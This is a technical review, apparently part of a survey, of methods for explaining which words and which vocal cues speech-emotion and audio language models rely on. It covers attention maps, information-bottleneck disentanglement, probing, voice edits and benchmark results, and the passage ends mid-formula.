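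Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Its square gives the share of variance that the line accounts for, which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 56% for 0.75. Neither the coefficient nor its square is a share of relevance. Suppose four frames hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the relevance, and their attention weights are 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28. The correlation is 1, even though the attention map is almost flat.

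The coefficient also depends on how much irrelevant audio the recording contains. If two of four frames each hold half the relevance and one of them receives all the attention weight, the correlation is 0.58. Adding four frames with no relevance and no weight raises it to 0.65, although the attention weight still falls on a frame with only half of the relevance. The study calculates its correlations over all tokens and time steps of a speech segment, and most time steps have little relevance to any given token.

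The coefficients indicate moderate agreement, which varies a lot within a model. In the smallest model, correlations between single heads and the input map ranged from −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging the heads within each layer gave correlations below 0.2 in the first two layers and 0.59 in the last. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from SPES, whose random masks add noise. Correlating two separate SPES runs would give a realistic upper limit for the coefficient.

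The researchers attribute the encoder map's higher correlations to context mixing. This is probably part of the reason, but the input map also lost information when they reduced each time step to one score, a reduction the encoder map didn't need.

They also removed the top-ranked audio and measured the area under the word-error curve, where higher is better. Cross-attention scored 41.2 and the full SPES map scored 91.3. However, the full map can select individual frequencies, while attention can only select moments. When the SPES map was reduced to time steps, it scored 52.9. About 38 of the 50 points between attention and the full map therefore reflect the loss of frequency detail, and about 12 reflect the difference between attention and masking at the same resolution.

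### LEAF-X

Better results might come from choosing and weighting the heads more carefully. Ranjan and colleagues do this in LEAF-X, which computes scores for each token as follows:

1. Multiply each attention weight by the size of the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that weight. This lowers weights that barely affect the token.
2. Measure how spread out each head's weights are by their entropy, H = −Σ aₜ ln aₜ, and average the heads of a layer with weights of (1 − H / ln T)^(1/τ), where T is the number of frames and τ is a setting, usually 1.
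3. Combine the layers by attention rollout, which passes the scores from one layer to the next through the attention weights.
4. Switch off the cross-attention of one layer at a time and measure how much the token's loss increases. Average the maps from the different layers in proportion to these increases.

With four frames and τ = 1, a head with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 counts for 0.88 in step 2, while a head with four equal weights counts for 0. Concentration only suggests that a head is important, because a head can concentrate on a frame that has no effect on the output. The gradients in step 1 partly correct for this, but LEAF-X uses only their absolute values, so its scores have no sign. LEAF-X also converts an encoder frame's position directly into a time in the recording, without correcting for context mixing in the encoder.

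Ranjan and colleagues compared LEAF-X with seven other methods on Whisper large-v3, using audiobook recordings. The closest competitors were SaCo, which also combines gradients with attention rollout, and Transformer Attribution, which propagates relevance backwards through the attention layers.

| Measure | LEAF-X | SaCo | Transformer Attribution | Raw attention | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
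| Deletion (marked lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Overlap with the spoken word | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Sparsity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Stability under small changes | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.01–0.03 |

The lead over SaCo is clearly larger than the stated spread only for stability, where it is 0.06. The leads in deletion and infidelity (the mismatch between scores and the effects of random changes) are about the size of the spread, and SaCo is slightly ahead on overlap. The spread is ambiguous because Ranjan and colleagues describe it as a deviation "across utterances/seeds". Averaging over a big test set removes most of the variation between utterances but not the variation between seeds.

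A more serious problem is that the deletion results treat lower scores as better, while the measure's published definition implies that higher scores are better. It defines the score as the area under a curve of *drops* in the token's log-probability as the top-ranked frames are removed, and removing important frames causes large drops. Taken literally, the definition would make LEAF-X the worst of the eight methods. It seems more likely that the researchers measured the remaining probability and described the calculation incorrectly, because they also interpret separate curves of word error as favouring LEAF-X. It is worth checking the code before citing the deletion result.

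The normalisation also makes the sizes of the gaps hard to interpret. Ranjan and colleagues rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1, using its minimum and maximum across all methods. If they had rescaled the averages in the table, one method would score 0 and another 1 on every measure, but the deletion scores of the eight methods run from 0.45 to 0.72. The endpoints must therefore come from other values, perhaps those of single utterances. Without knowing them, readers can't convert a gap of 0.06 back to log-probability, and any percentage improvement depends on which value was set to 0.

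Comparisons between versions of LEAF-X suggest that the entropy weighting matters more than the layer ablation. Removing the entropy weighting changed the deletion score from 0.45 to 0.57 and lowered the overlap with the spoken word from 0.72 to 0.62. Removing the layer ablation changed each measure by only 0.01 to 0.04, and this step needs an extra run per layer for every token, so most analysts could probably skip it.

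### Attentive pooling and emotion

*Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition Through Attentive Pooling* (Leygue, Sabourin and colleagues, 2025) examined the pooling weights of an emotion classifier on podcast recordings. On average, 15% of the frames held 80% of the weight. Breaths, laughter, other non-speech sounds and stressed vowels received high weights unusually often. The weights correlated only weakly with loudness (0.20), so the most heavily weighted frames were not simply the loudest ones.

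In their abstract, Leygue and colleagues restate this as a claim that 15% of frames "capture 80 percent of emotion cues". The weights alone can't establish that, because each frame of the Transformer encoder's output may contain cues from elsewhere in the utterance, and a highly weighted frame may have little effect on the label. The classifier also uses a transcript of the recording, which a separate text model processes. On its own, the text model achieved a higher F1 score than the audio model (0.317 compared with 0.292), so some predictions may depend mainly on the transcript.

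The classifier also works without concentrated weights. With plain averaging, which weights every frame equally, the combined system reached an F1 score of 0.356, compared with 0.388 for the attentive pooling that Leygue and colleagues analysed.

Two experiments on the trained classifier would show whether the top 15% of frames drive its predictions. One removes these encoder frames just before pooling and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. The other masks the same moments in the recording and runs the encoder again. Both should keep the transcript fixed and compare the change in the label's probability with the change from removing equally many random frames, in runs of similar length. Together they separate cases that look identical on an attention map:

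| Removing the encoder frames | Masking the audio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Large effect | The label depends on the sound at these moments |
| Large effect | Small effect | The frames hold information from elsewhere in the recording |
| Small effect | Large effect | The sound matters through other frames, or the classifier reacts to the mask |
| Small effect | Small effect | Other frames or the transcript provide enough evidence |

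### Attention over whole seconds of audio

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with masking in language models that take audio as input, without using correlations. It divides the audio into units of about one second, averages the attention weights over all heads in the last third of the layers, and adds up the weight that falls on each unit while the model writes a sentence or a whole answer. Adding up the weights matters because the weight on one second of audio is spread over many positions, none of which may stand out.

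To test the scores, Yan and colleagues replaced the top-ranked units with silence at the recording's noise level and measured how much the log-probability of the model's original answer fell. They defined "lift" as this fall minus the fall from silencing the same number of random units. In one run on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, silencing the top 20% of the audio made the average token of the answer about 13% less probable, compared with 7% for random units.

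The table shows the lift on questions about audio clips when each method chose 20% of the audio:

| Method | Extra model runs per question | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between sound and answer | 0 | 0.034 | 0.067 |
| OmniTrace | 0 | 0.077 | 0.136 |
| OmniTrace with trained head weights | 0 | 0.081 | 0.169 |
| Leave-one-out | 17 | 0.100 | 0.189 |
| Linear model fitted to random masks | 28 | 0.099 | 0.193 |

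OmniTrace thus achieves 77% of the lift of leave-one-out on the first model and 72% on the second, without running the model again. These percentages are ratios between the effects of two selections, unlike those for cross-attention, but they don't measure how much of all relevance OmniTrace finds. The comparison favours leave-one-out because it chooses its units with the same silencing operation that the test uses.

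OmniTrace did worse compared with leave-one-out when it could select less audio. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it achieved 67% of leave-one-out's lift when each method selected a tenth of the recording and 89% when each selected half. It is therefore least reliable for finding the one short stretch that mattered, which is the task many users have in mind.

The trained version learns a weight for each attention head from 32 random maskings per training question. Learning these weights raised the share from 72% to 89% on MiniCPM-o 4.5, and about four-fifths of the learned weight fell outside the last third of the layers. The best layers to read therefore differ between models, and an analyst has to do some masking first to find them.

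Asking the model which seconds it used worked less well. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave a valid time span in 38% of its answers about audio, and 32 of the 120 answers with a time span repeated the example from the instructions. When the span was valid, silencing the units OmniTrace selected had 3.1 times the effect of silencing the same number of units the model cited.

One-second units probably help attention in these tests, because an encoder frame that draws on sounds a few hundred milliseconds away often still falls in the same unit as those sounds. But they are too coarse to separate neighbouring words, most of which last well under a second. The selected audio also depends on unit length. When Yan and colleagues merged the units into two-second ones and again selected 20% of the audio, the two selections shared only 53% of the time that either covered. With four-second units, the figure was 42%.

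## Separating words from voice inside the model

The methods described so far would give "fine" in an angry "I'm fine" a single score, whether the model relied on the word or on the voice. In *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, Mohebbi and colleagues derive two vectors from each encoder frame, one for what the speaker said and one for how they said it, and give the frame a separate score for each. They leave the encoder unchanged and train two small networks on top of it.

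### The information bottleneck

Each small network squeezes the encoder frame h through a noisy channel. For each of 128 numbers, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. During training, the software draws each number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. A decoder then has to predict a target y, such as a transcript or an emotion label, from the resulting vector z. Training minimises

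loss = average of [ −ln q(y | z) ] + β · average of KL( p(z | h), r(z) )

The first term is the task loss. q(y | z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct answer, so the term is small when z contains the information the task needs.

The second term, the information loss, penalizes the network for the information it keeps about each frame. It measures how far p(z | h), the distribution for this particular frame, is from r(z), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is the same for every frame. For one of the 128 numbers, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero because the number is noise that carries no information about the frame. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, a precise value far from the average, it is about 3.8. Keeping such a number therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the task loss by more than 3.8β.

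This loss is a computable substitute for the information bottleneck principle, which minimises −I(Z, Y) + β · I(H, Z). The mutual information I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so the goal is a Z that contains much information about the target and little else about the input.

Mohebbi and colleagues found that fixing the weight β at 0.1 or 0.3 left too much irrelevant information in z, while fixing it at 0.5 or more stopped the networks from learning to transcribe. They therefore raise β steadily from 0.1 to 1 during training, so that the network first finds useful features and then has to compress them.

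### Why the text comes first

Stage 1 produces the textual vector. The target is the transcript, and the task loss is the CTC loss. Mohebbi and colleagues train on 17.4 hours of audiobooks and volunteers' read sentences. A transcript doesn't record pitch or loudness, so keeping them does little to lower the CTC loss, and training penalizes the network for the extra information.

In stage 2, the model predicts one of four emotions. A second network of the same design produces the acoustic vector, and the decoder receives it together with the textual vector from stage 1, which no longer changes. Because the textual vector already supplies the words, repeating them in the acoustic vector would increase the information penalty without improving the prediction. The acoustic vector should therefore keep only the information beyond the words that helps predict the emotion.

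The order matters because both words and voice help to predict emotion. If the first network were trained to predict emotion, it would keep "I'm so happy" and a cheerful tone in the same vector, and a second stage could not separate them. Transcription is a suitable first task because it needs only the words. The textual vectors also don't depend on the emotion task, so an analyst can reuse them for another target and train only stage 2, which takes a few minutes.

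Mohebbi and colleagues tested the value of training in stages by training both networks at once instead. The printed formula for the joint loss subtracts the information losses, presumably a misprint, since that would reward storing as much information as possible. With joint training, emotion accuracy was 1 to 7 percentage points lower on the seven encoders they compared, and the word error rate of the base-size wav2vec 2.0 rose from 45% to 100%. This comparison does not test the reverse order, so the case for putting text first depends on the argument above.

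### Checks on the separation

Mohebbi and colleagues checked what each vector contains by training probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a vector. For the large wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on transcribed speech, probes on the textual vector had a word error rate of 15% and identified the speaker's gender 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes on the acoustic vector for emotion had a word error rate of 100% and identified gender 66% of the time.

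Results for the base-size model without fine-tuning show what the information loss contributes:

| Vector | Word error rate | Mean loudness | Mean pitch | Gender | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4% |
| Original encoder frame | 61% | 63% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Textual | 48% | 25% | 27% | 55% | 7% |
| Acoustic | 100% | 39% | 44% | 77% | 40% |
| Textual, without information loss | 34% | 39% | 65% | 91% | 90% |
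| Acoustic, without information loss | 100% | 37% | 44% | 73% | 37% |

Without the information loss, a vector trained only to transcribe still identifies the speaker 90% of the time, so training on text alone does not remove the voice. The acoustic vector fails at transcription with or without the information loss, so its 100% error rate is not evidence that the loss kept words out of it.

That error rate is also a coarse test. A vector could contain enough information to distinguish vowels from consonants, or to identify a few sounds typical of swear words, and still produce a transcript with every word wrong. Counting errors in single speech sounds would detect more of this information. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (Guta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a related method, which expands each encoder frame into 5,120 numbers,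 at most 256 of them active at a time, and assigns each number to a linguistic or a paralinguistic route. Extra classifiers, called adversaries, try to recover the wrong kind of information from each route, and training uses them to remove it. In one version trained without adversaries, the error rate on speech sounds from the paralinguistic route was only 12%, so the route still contained nearly all of the words. Adding adversaries raised the rate to 80%.

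The pitch and loudness probes have a similar gap. They predict the quartile of an utterance's mean pitch or loudness among the recordings. A probe can fail to predict this from a textual vector that still encodes a rise in pitch on the last word, and such local changes matter more for a method that scores frames.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) test whether a representation retains the speaker's voice. They train a generator to produce speech from the representation alone, then compare the result with the original recording. Any trace of the speaker's voice in the generated speech must have come through the representation. With a 256-dimensional vector trained to transcribe with CTC, the generated voice matched the original speaker's gender 99% of the time, and the two pitch contours correlated at 0.83. Reducing the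 vector to 8 dimensions lowered these figures to 72% and 0.35. Quantizing the 256-dimensional vector to one of 1,024 discrete codes lowered them to 55% and 0.36.

Torres and colleagues therefore agree with Mohebbi and colleagues that separating words from voice requires both a transcription target and a tight bottleneck. They also find that the pitch correlation can't reach zero, because a sentence's words constrain its intonation. Even probabilities for 40 speech sounds, with no other information about the voice, gave a correlation of 0.31. Running the same generator on the textual vectors of Mohebbi and colleagues would show how close their correlation comes to 0.31.

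The acoustic vector also leaves out some information about the voice. The speaker can be identified from it 40% of the time, compared with 100% for the original encoder frame, because stage 2 drops information that isn't needed to predict the emotion label. In this method, "acoustic" means "useful for predicting the target label and missing from the textual vector", so the same recording has a different acoustic vector when the target is the speaker's identity.

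### Words and voice across the layers

By default, the method uses a weighted average of all encoder layers. Mohebbi and colleagues also trained both stages on one layer at a time, then trained new classifiers to predict emotion from the textual or the acoustic vectors alone. They call the resulting accuracies that layer's textual and acoustic contributions.

All the encoders predicted emotion best from their middle layers. In HuBERT, the acoustic contribution was largest in the middle layers, while the textual contribution was largest in the last layer. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 for transcription mainly changed its last layers, which became much better at transcription. In those layers, the textual contribution to emotion prediction rose and the acoustic contribution fell, probably because information about letters replaced information about the voice.

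*How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a speech recogniser. Of all the layers, the middle ones gave the best reconstruction of prosody (pitch, loudness and timing). A linear model using the last layer explained only 20% of the variance.

Whisper doesn't fit this pattern. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise seven speaking styles, such as whispering and laughing, in recordings of the same sentences. Accuracy rose from about 51% in Whisper large-v2's first encoder layer to about 83% in its last. One possible reason is that the last layer of the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 produces letters directly, whereas Whisper's decoder produces the text. The probes also used averages over whole utterances, which make whispering easier to recognise than a few frames would. An analyst therefore can't assume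 that an encoder's late layers have lost the voice without measuring it.

### Two relevance scores for each frame

To turn the vectors into an attribution, Mohebbi and colleagues use attentive pooling. The pooling weights of the acoustic vectors are the acoustic relevance scores, and attention over the textual vectors gives the textual relevance scores in the same way. For a tense "I'm fine" with a pause in the middle, the scores might look like this after summing over frames (invented numbers):

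| | "I'm" | Pause | "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual relevance | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Acoustic relevance | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

An analyst can see from the two rows that the pause mattered for the voice but not for the words. The analyst can't conclude from them that the word "fine" mattered slightly more than its tone, because each row adds up to 1 even if the classifier ignores that channel. To compare the channels, the analyst could replace all the textual vectors with their average, then do the same with the acoustic vectors, and see which change lowers the label's probability more.

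The usual doubts about attention weights apply to both rows, and separating words from voice doesn't undo the context mixing in the encoder.

Mohebbi and colleagues checked the scores against cues expected to matter, using acted conversations from the IEMOCAP corpus. They marked frames at peaks and valleys of intensity (loudness) and pitch, and frames within positive or negative words. They multiplied each frame's relevance by its mark and added up the products. For comparison, they applied integrated gradients to a separate classifier trained on the original encoder frames.

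| Method | Intensity | Pitch | Sentiment words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic attention | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Textual attention | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Each entry is roughly the share of a method's relevance that falls on marked frames, because each method's scores add up to 1 and the marks range from 0 to 1. About 41% of acoustic attention falls on peaks and valleys of loudness, twice the share for integrated gradients. The share of textual attention that falls on sentiment words is three times the share for either of the other methods.

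These comparisons work only within a column. A uniform map, which gives every frame the same score, would get an entry equal to the share of marked frames, and that share probably differs between loudness peaks and sentiment words. If 15% of frames lie at a loudness peak or valley, a uniform map would match textual attention's 0.15 for intensity. The table has no row for a uniform map, although adding one would take almost no work.

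Even with that row, the table would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, since the classifier might rely on something else that coincides with loud speech. With two separate vectors, an analyst could test faithfulness more directly by replacing only the acoustic vectors of the highest-scoring frames with an average acoustic vector, then comparing the effect on the label with that of doing the same to equally many random frames. The textual scores could be tested the same way by replacing only the textual vectors.

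### Loudness in the textual scores

Textual attention aligns equally with intensity and with sentiment words, at 0.15 each. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that this is because people often emphasise emotional words, so attention to the word also lands on a peak in loudness. This is plausible, but there are at least three other explanations.

The overlap may be no larger than an even map would produce, or some loudness information may remain in the textual vectors, since the probes tested only the average over an utterance. The textual vectors may also predict loudness from the speech sounds alone. Vowels are louder than most consonants, and speech is louder than silence, so a vector that identifies the sound reveals much of the loudness contour even if it contains no information about emphasis.

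The results of Guta and colleagues support this last explanation. On podcast recordings, probes predicted frame-by-frame energy from the linguistic route with correlations of 0.78 to 0.90, even after adversarial training meant to remove it. For pitch, the correlations were only 0.08 to 0.24. Loudness seems to be much harder than pitch to separate from the words.

Recordings of one sentence with the emphasis on different words would help to decide between these explanations. For example, a speaker could say "I really hate this" once with the stress on "hate" and once on "this". If the textual scores stay on "hate" both times, emphasis on emotional words explains the overlap. If they move to "this", the textual vectors contain some of the speaker's emphasis. If they are highest on vowels in both versions, regardless of meaning, the speech sounds are probably responsible.

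### From a new classifier to a deployed model

The larger problem is that the scores describe classifiers that Mohebbi and colleagues trained for the purpose. A company's emotion model has its own final layers, and training has often changed its encoder too. One model could rely on words and another on tone even if both were built on the same encoder, and applying the two-stage method to the original encoder would produce the same scores for both.

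Later work on language models that take audio as input suggests that this gap can be very wide. Koduru and colleagues could read the speaking style from the audio encoders of three such models with 82% to 85% accuracy. When asked to describe the speaker's tone, the models were right only 20%, 23% and 54% of the time, where chance is 14%. One model, Chroma, described "Go to hell!" as angry whichever of the seven styles it was spoken in, including laughing.

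The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the probes had learned the seven categories while the models answered in their own words, and few people would call a tone "enunciated". But this can't explain the results for whispering. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised it 94% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 1% of the time, although probes did about equally well on both models' encoders.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, looked for where such information gets lost. They tested four audio language models on recordings with matched words but different intonation or emotion. In seven of eleven combinations of model and dataset, they could read the right category from the model's late layers, but the model's answers used it only partly or not at all.

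In one intervention, they calculated the average difference between the internal states for, say, angry and neutral speech, and added it to a late layer. This shifted the answer in the expected direction in all 18 combinations they tried. For Qwen2.5-Omni on one dataset, the share of angry recordings labelled "angry" rose from 37% to 100%. But the edit also changed the label of some neutral recordings to "angry", so it pushed the model towards one answer instead of restoring its ability to tell the two apart. The experiment shows that the model can respond to this information when someone amplifies it, but not how much the unedited model uses it.

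An emotion classifier trained on emotion labels has more reason to use the voice than a language model trained mostly to produce text, so its gap may well be smaller. Finding out requires an experiment on the deployed model itself. One template is amnesic probing, which *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes for text models. Adapted to emotion, it would go as follows:

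1. Check that a layer of the deployed model contains information about the tone of voice.
2. Remove that information from the layer and measure how much worse the model's emotion labels become.
3. Remove an equal amount of random information and check that this does less damage.
4. Put the information about tone back and check that the accuracy recovers.

A variant would exchange only the voice between two recordings inside the model. The two-stage method can't do this as it stands, because it can't turn its two vectors back into an encoder frame. Guta and colleagues use a method that can make this conversion. For 250 pairs of recordings by different speakers, they combined the linguistic route of the first recording with the paralinguistic route of the second. Separate classifiers then recognised at least 99% of the first recording's speech sounds and identified the second recording's speaker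 in 97% to 98% of cases.

They didn't pass these combined frames to an emotion model. Doing so could show whether the model's label follows the words or the voice, and exchanging single frames could test the relevance scores. Reconstruction loses some detail, so the analyst should first check that reconstruction alone doesn't change the label.

A developer could avoid the problem by deploying the two-stage classifier itself. The scores would then come from the model in use, and only the doubts about attention would remain. This doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. With the large fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, the two-stage classifier labelled 63% of emotions correctly, compared with 62% for a classifier on the original encoder frames. With Whisper small, the two-stage classifier labelled 72% correctly, compared with 63% for the classifier on the original frames.

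### Information that words and voice share

Words and tone often agree. Someone who says "I'm furious" usually sounds furious, so either would be enough to predict the label. The two-stage method assigns such shared information to the text by construction, because the acoustic vector earns nothing for repeating what the decoder already has. Suppose that words alone raise a classifier's accuracy by 20 points above chance, voice alone raises it by 40, and both together by 50 (invented numbers):

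| Order | Credit to words | Credit to voice |
|---|---|---|
| Words first | 20 | 30 |
| Voice first | 10 | 40 |
| Average of both orders | 15 | 35 |

The last row is the Shapley value of each channel. The two-stage method corresponds to the first row, so it can understate the voice's importance. When an angry word is spoken in an angry tone, a low acoustic score on that frame may mean only that the word had already accounted for the anger.

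How much the order of the stages matters depends on how much information about emotion the words and voice share. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much the audio and the transcript of single podcast sentences reveal about emotion, divided into ten categories. The audio provided 0.46 bits beyond the transcript, and its total was more than ten times the transcript's, so the transcript provided at most about 0.05 bits. Words and voice can't share more information than the words contain, so on these figures the order of the stages would hardly matter.

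That estimate probably understates how much the words convey about emotion, since it relies on how well versions of GPT-2, an old language model, could predict the emotion. The podcast classifier that Leygue and colleagues studied did better from the transcript than from the audio. Yadavalli and colleagues also note that they can't directly measure the information about emotion that words and prosody share, because no available model takes prosody without words as its input. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) measures the overlap between the two, but not how much of it concerns emotion.

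Guta and colleagues do the opposite, pushing shared information towards the voice. They train the paralinguistic route to recognise emotion and use an adversary to remove emotion from the linguistic route. Probes on the linguistic route still recognised emotions with an average recall of 48% to 60%, compared with 60% to 68% for the paralinguistic route. The emotional information left in the linguistic route could come from the meaning of the words, which belongs there, or from leftover traces of tone.

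Recordings of identical sentences in different emotions can separate these two possibilities, because the words then can't predict the label. Mohebbi and colleagues ran their networks on such a corpus, in which 24 actors speak the same two sentences. In their plots, the textual vectors clustered by sentence and the acoustic vectors roughly by emotion. Training an emotion classifier on those textual vectors and testing it on new actors would measure how much emotional information from the voice remains in them, since any accuracy above chance would have to come from the voice.

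An analyst could measure the effect of training order by training an acoustic vector first, with an adversary to keep out word information, and then adding a textual vector for whatever else is needed to predict the label. Where a frame's acoustic score rises sharply under the new order, words and voice carry the same evidence.

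## Changing the words or the voice to see which one counts

An analyst can find out whether a model relies on the words or the voice by changing one and keeping the other fixed. This takes only recordings and the model's output, so unlike the two-stage method of Mohebbi and colleagues, it can test a deployed model directly.

### A two-by-two test

Suppose an actor reads a neutral sentence, "The meeting starts at ten", and an angry one, "I've had enough of you", each in a neutral and an angry voice. A classifier returns these probabilities of "angry" (invented numbers):

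| | Neutral voice | Angry voice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Angry words | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Angry words raise the probability by 0.40 in a neutral voice and by 0.55 in an angry one, so the average word effect is 0.475. An angry voice raises the probability by 0.30 with neutral words and by 0.45 with angry ones, so the average voice effect is 0.375. These averages are the Shapley values of words and voice, and they add up to 0.85, the total rise from 0.05 to 0.90.

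The interaction is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 on the probability scale but only about 0.07 on the log-odds scale, where the word effect is 2.8 and the voice effect is 2.4. Most of the apparent reinforcement between words and voice comes from the way probabilities flatten near 0, so it makes sense to report both scales.

The effects also depend on how angry the words and the voice are. A string of insults in a mildly irritated voice would make almost any classifier seem to rely on words. Listeners can rate the sentences and voices for anger beforehand, so the analyst can choose ones of similar strength.

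Comparing the four recordings shows how much the words and the voice each matter, which a frame map can't show. But the comparison can't locate either effect in time, because the whole sentence changes at once. To test the effect of one word's tone, the analyst could splice a calm "enough" into the angry reading. The splice itself may affect the model, so a second version should use an "enough" from another angry reading as a control.

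### Editing the voice in real recordings

Pastor and colleagues combine word masking with edits to the voice and the recording conditions. To score a property p, such as pitch, they edit the whole recording x several times and average the fall in the label's probability:

r(x, p) = average of [ f(x) − f(x̃) ] over the edited copies x̃

They shifted the pitch up or down by as much as five semitones, changed the duration to between 55% and 145% of the original, added white noise at 11 levels, and simulated the echo of five room sizes. They applied the method to 3,793 English voice commands, 1,441 Italian ones and 942 acted utterances from IEMOCAP. The models were wav2vec 2.0 for English and its multilingual relative XLS-R for Italian.

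These are the scores for two of the acted utterances, both of which the classifier labelled correctly:

| Edit | "It's really romantic" (happy) | "What am I gonna do, huh?" (sad) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Slower | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Lower pitch | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Higher pitch | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Echo | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Noise | 0.74 | 0.09 |

The highest word scores were only 0.24, for "really", and 0.20, for "huh". The fourfold gap between the voice and word scores doesn't measure how much more the voice mattered, because masking removes one word while each edit changes the entire recording. The scores for different edits aren't comparable either, since each is an average over a range that the researchers chose.

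The pitch score for "happy" is also suspiciously sensitive. Lowering the pitch by half a semitone, or about 3%, cut the probability of "happy" from 0.95 to 0.33. People's pitch varies by much more than that within a sentence, so the classifier may have reacted to traces left by the audio processing. Adding echo, which doesn't change the speaker's emotion, had an even larger effect.

Pastor and colleagues consider the effect of tempo on the sad utterance plausible because speaking rate helps to convey sadness. But slowing the recording lowered the probability of "sad" almost as much as speeding it up, although slow speech usually sounds sadder. Averages over 50 "happy" and 50 "sad" predictions are better evidence that the classifier uses pitch. Pitch shifts affected "happy" but had a negligible effect on "sad", and a general sensitivity to edited audio wouldn't explain that difference.

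Pastor and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the word scores but not of the scores for pitch, tempo, noise and echo. When they masked the top-ranked words step by step, the probability of the emotion label fell by 0.51 on average with leave-one-out scores and by 0.27 with random scores. For commands, the falls were 0.47 to 0.69 with leave-one-out scores and 0.19 to 0.33 with random scores. Keeping only the top-ranked words lowered the probability of the emotion by 0.31, compared with 0.45 for random words. The researchers acknowledge that these tests favour the method because they use the same masking that produced the scores.

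They also asked 35 people who knew machine learning to judge explanations of commands. All of them preferred the word scores to random scores, and they rated the plausibility at 3.13 out of 4 for English and 3.37 for Italian. The study didn't test whether people find explanations convincing when they involve emotions or edits to the voice.

### Neutral synthetic speech

Speech synthesis can change the words while keeping the voice nearly constant. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, transcribed podcast recordings automatically and had a synthetic voice read the transcripts without emotional intonation. They then ran a wav2vec 2.0 model that predicts arousal, valence and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). The table gives the agreement with human ratings of the original recordings, where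 1 is perfect and 0 is none:

| Recordings | Model | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fine-tuned for emotion | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| Synthetic | Fine-tuned for emotion | 0.041 | 0.386 | 0.048 |
| Original | Encoder left unchanged | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.400 |
| Synthetic | Encoder left unchanged | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

The fine-tuned model could still predict valence fairly well from the words alone, even though the automatic transcripts had a word error rate of about 35%. It couldn't predict arousal or dominance from them. The version with an unchanged encoder started from the same pre-trained model but made almost no use of the words, so training can determine whether a classifier relies on them.

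In a second experiment, the synthetic voice read short sentences such as "That was an excellent flight". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average predicted valence was 0.40 for sentences with negative words, 0.57 for neutral ones and 0.69 for positive ones. Predicted arousal and dominance did not change significantly.

Adding a negation lowered the predicted valence even for negative sentences, where valence should have risen, though only the drop for neutral sentences was statistically significant. In the training data, utterances with more negations tended to have slightly lower valence ratings. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suspect the model learned this correlation as a shortcut. A frame map might mark "not" as relevant, but wouldn't show that the model treated it as a sign of lower valence in every sentence.

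These results cover only half of the two-by-two design. They show that words can change valence when the voice is neutral, but not how much the words matter when the voice is expressive.

### Neutral words in emotional voices

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested language models that take audio as input. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion in four conditions:

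- neutral words in emotional voices (3,428 questions)
- words and voice that express the same emotion (3,155)
- words and voice that conflict, taken from sarcastic scenes in TV shows (381)
- sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs (975)

They tested six models, one of which reads only text. These are the accuracies of the other five, in percent:

| Model | Neutral words, audio only | Neutral words, audio and transcript | Wordless sounds |
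|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 21.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| Uniform guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Most common label | 16.9 | 16.9 | 32.6 |

Uniform guessing picks every option equally often, and the last row always picks the most common correct label. Chen and colleagues also calculate what each model would score if it kept its own mix of answers but gave them at random:

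expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

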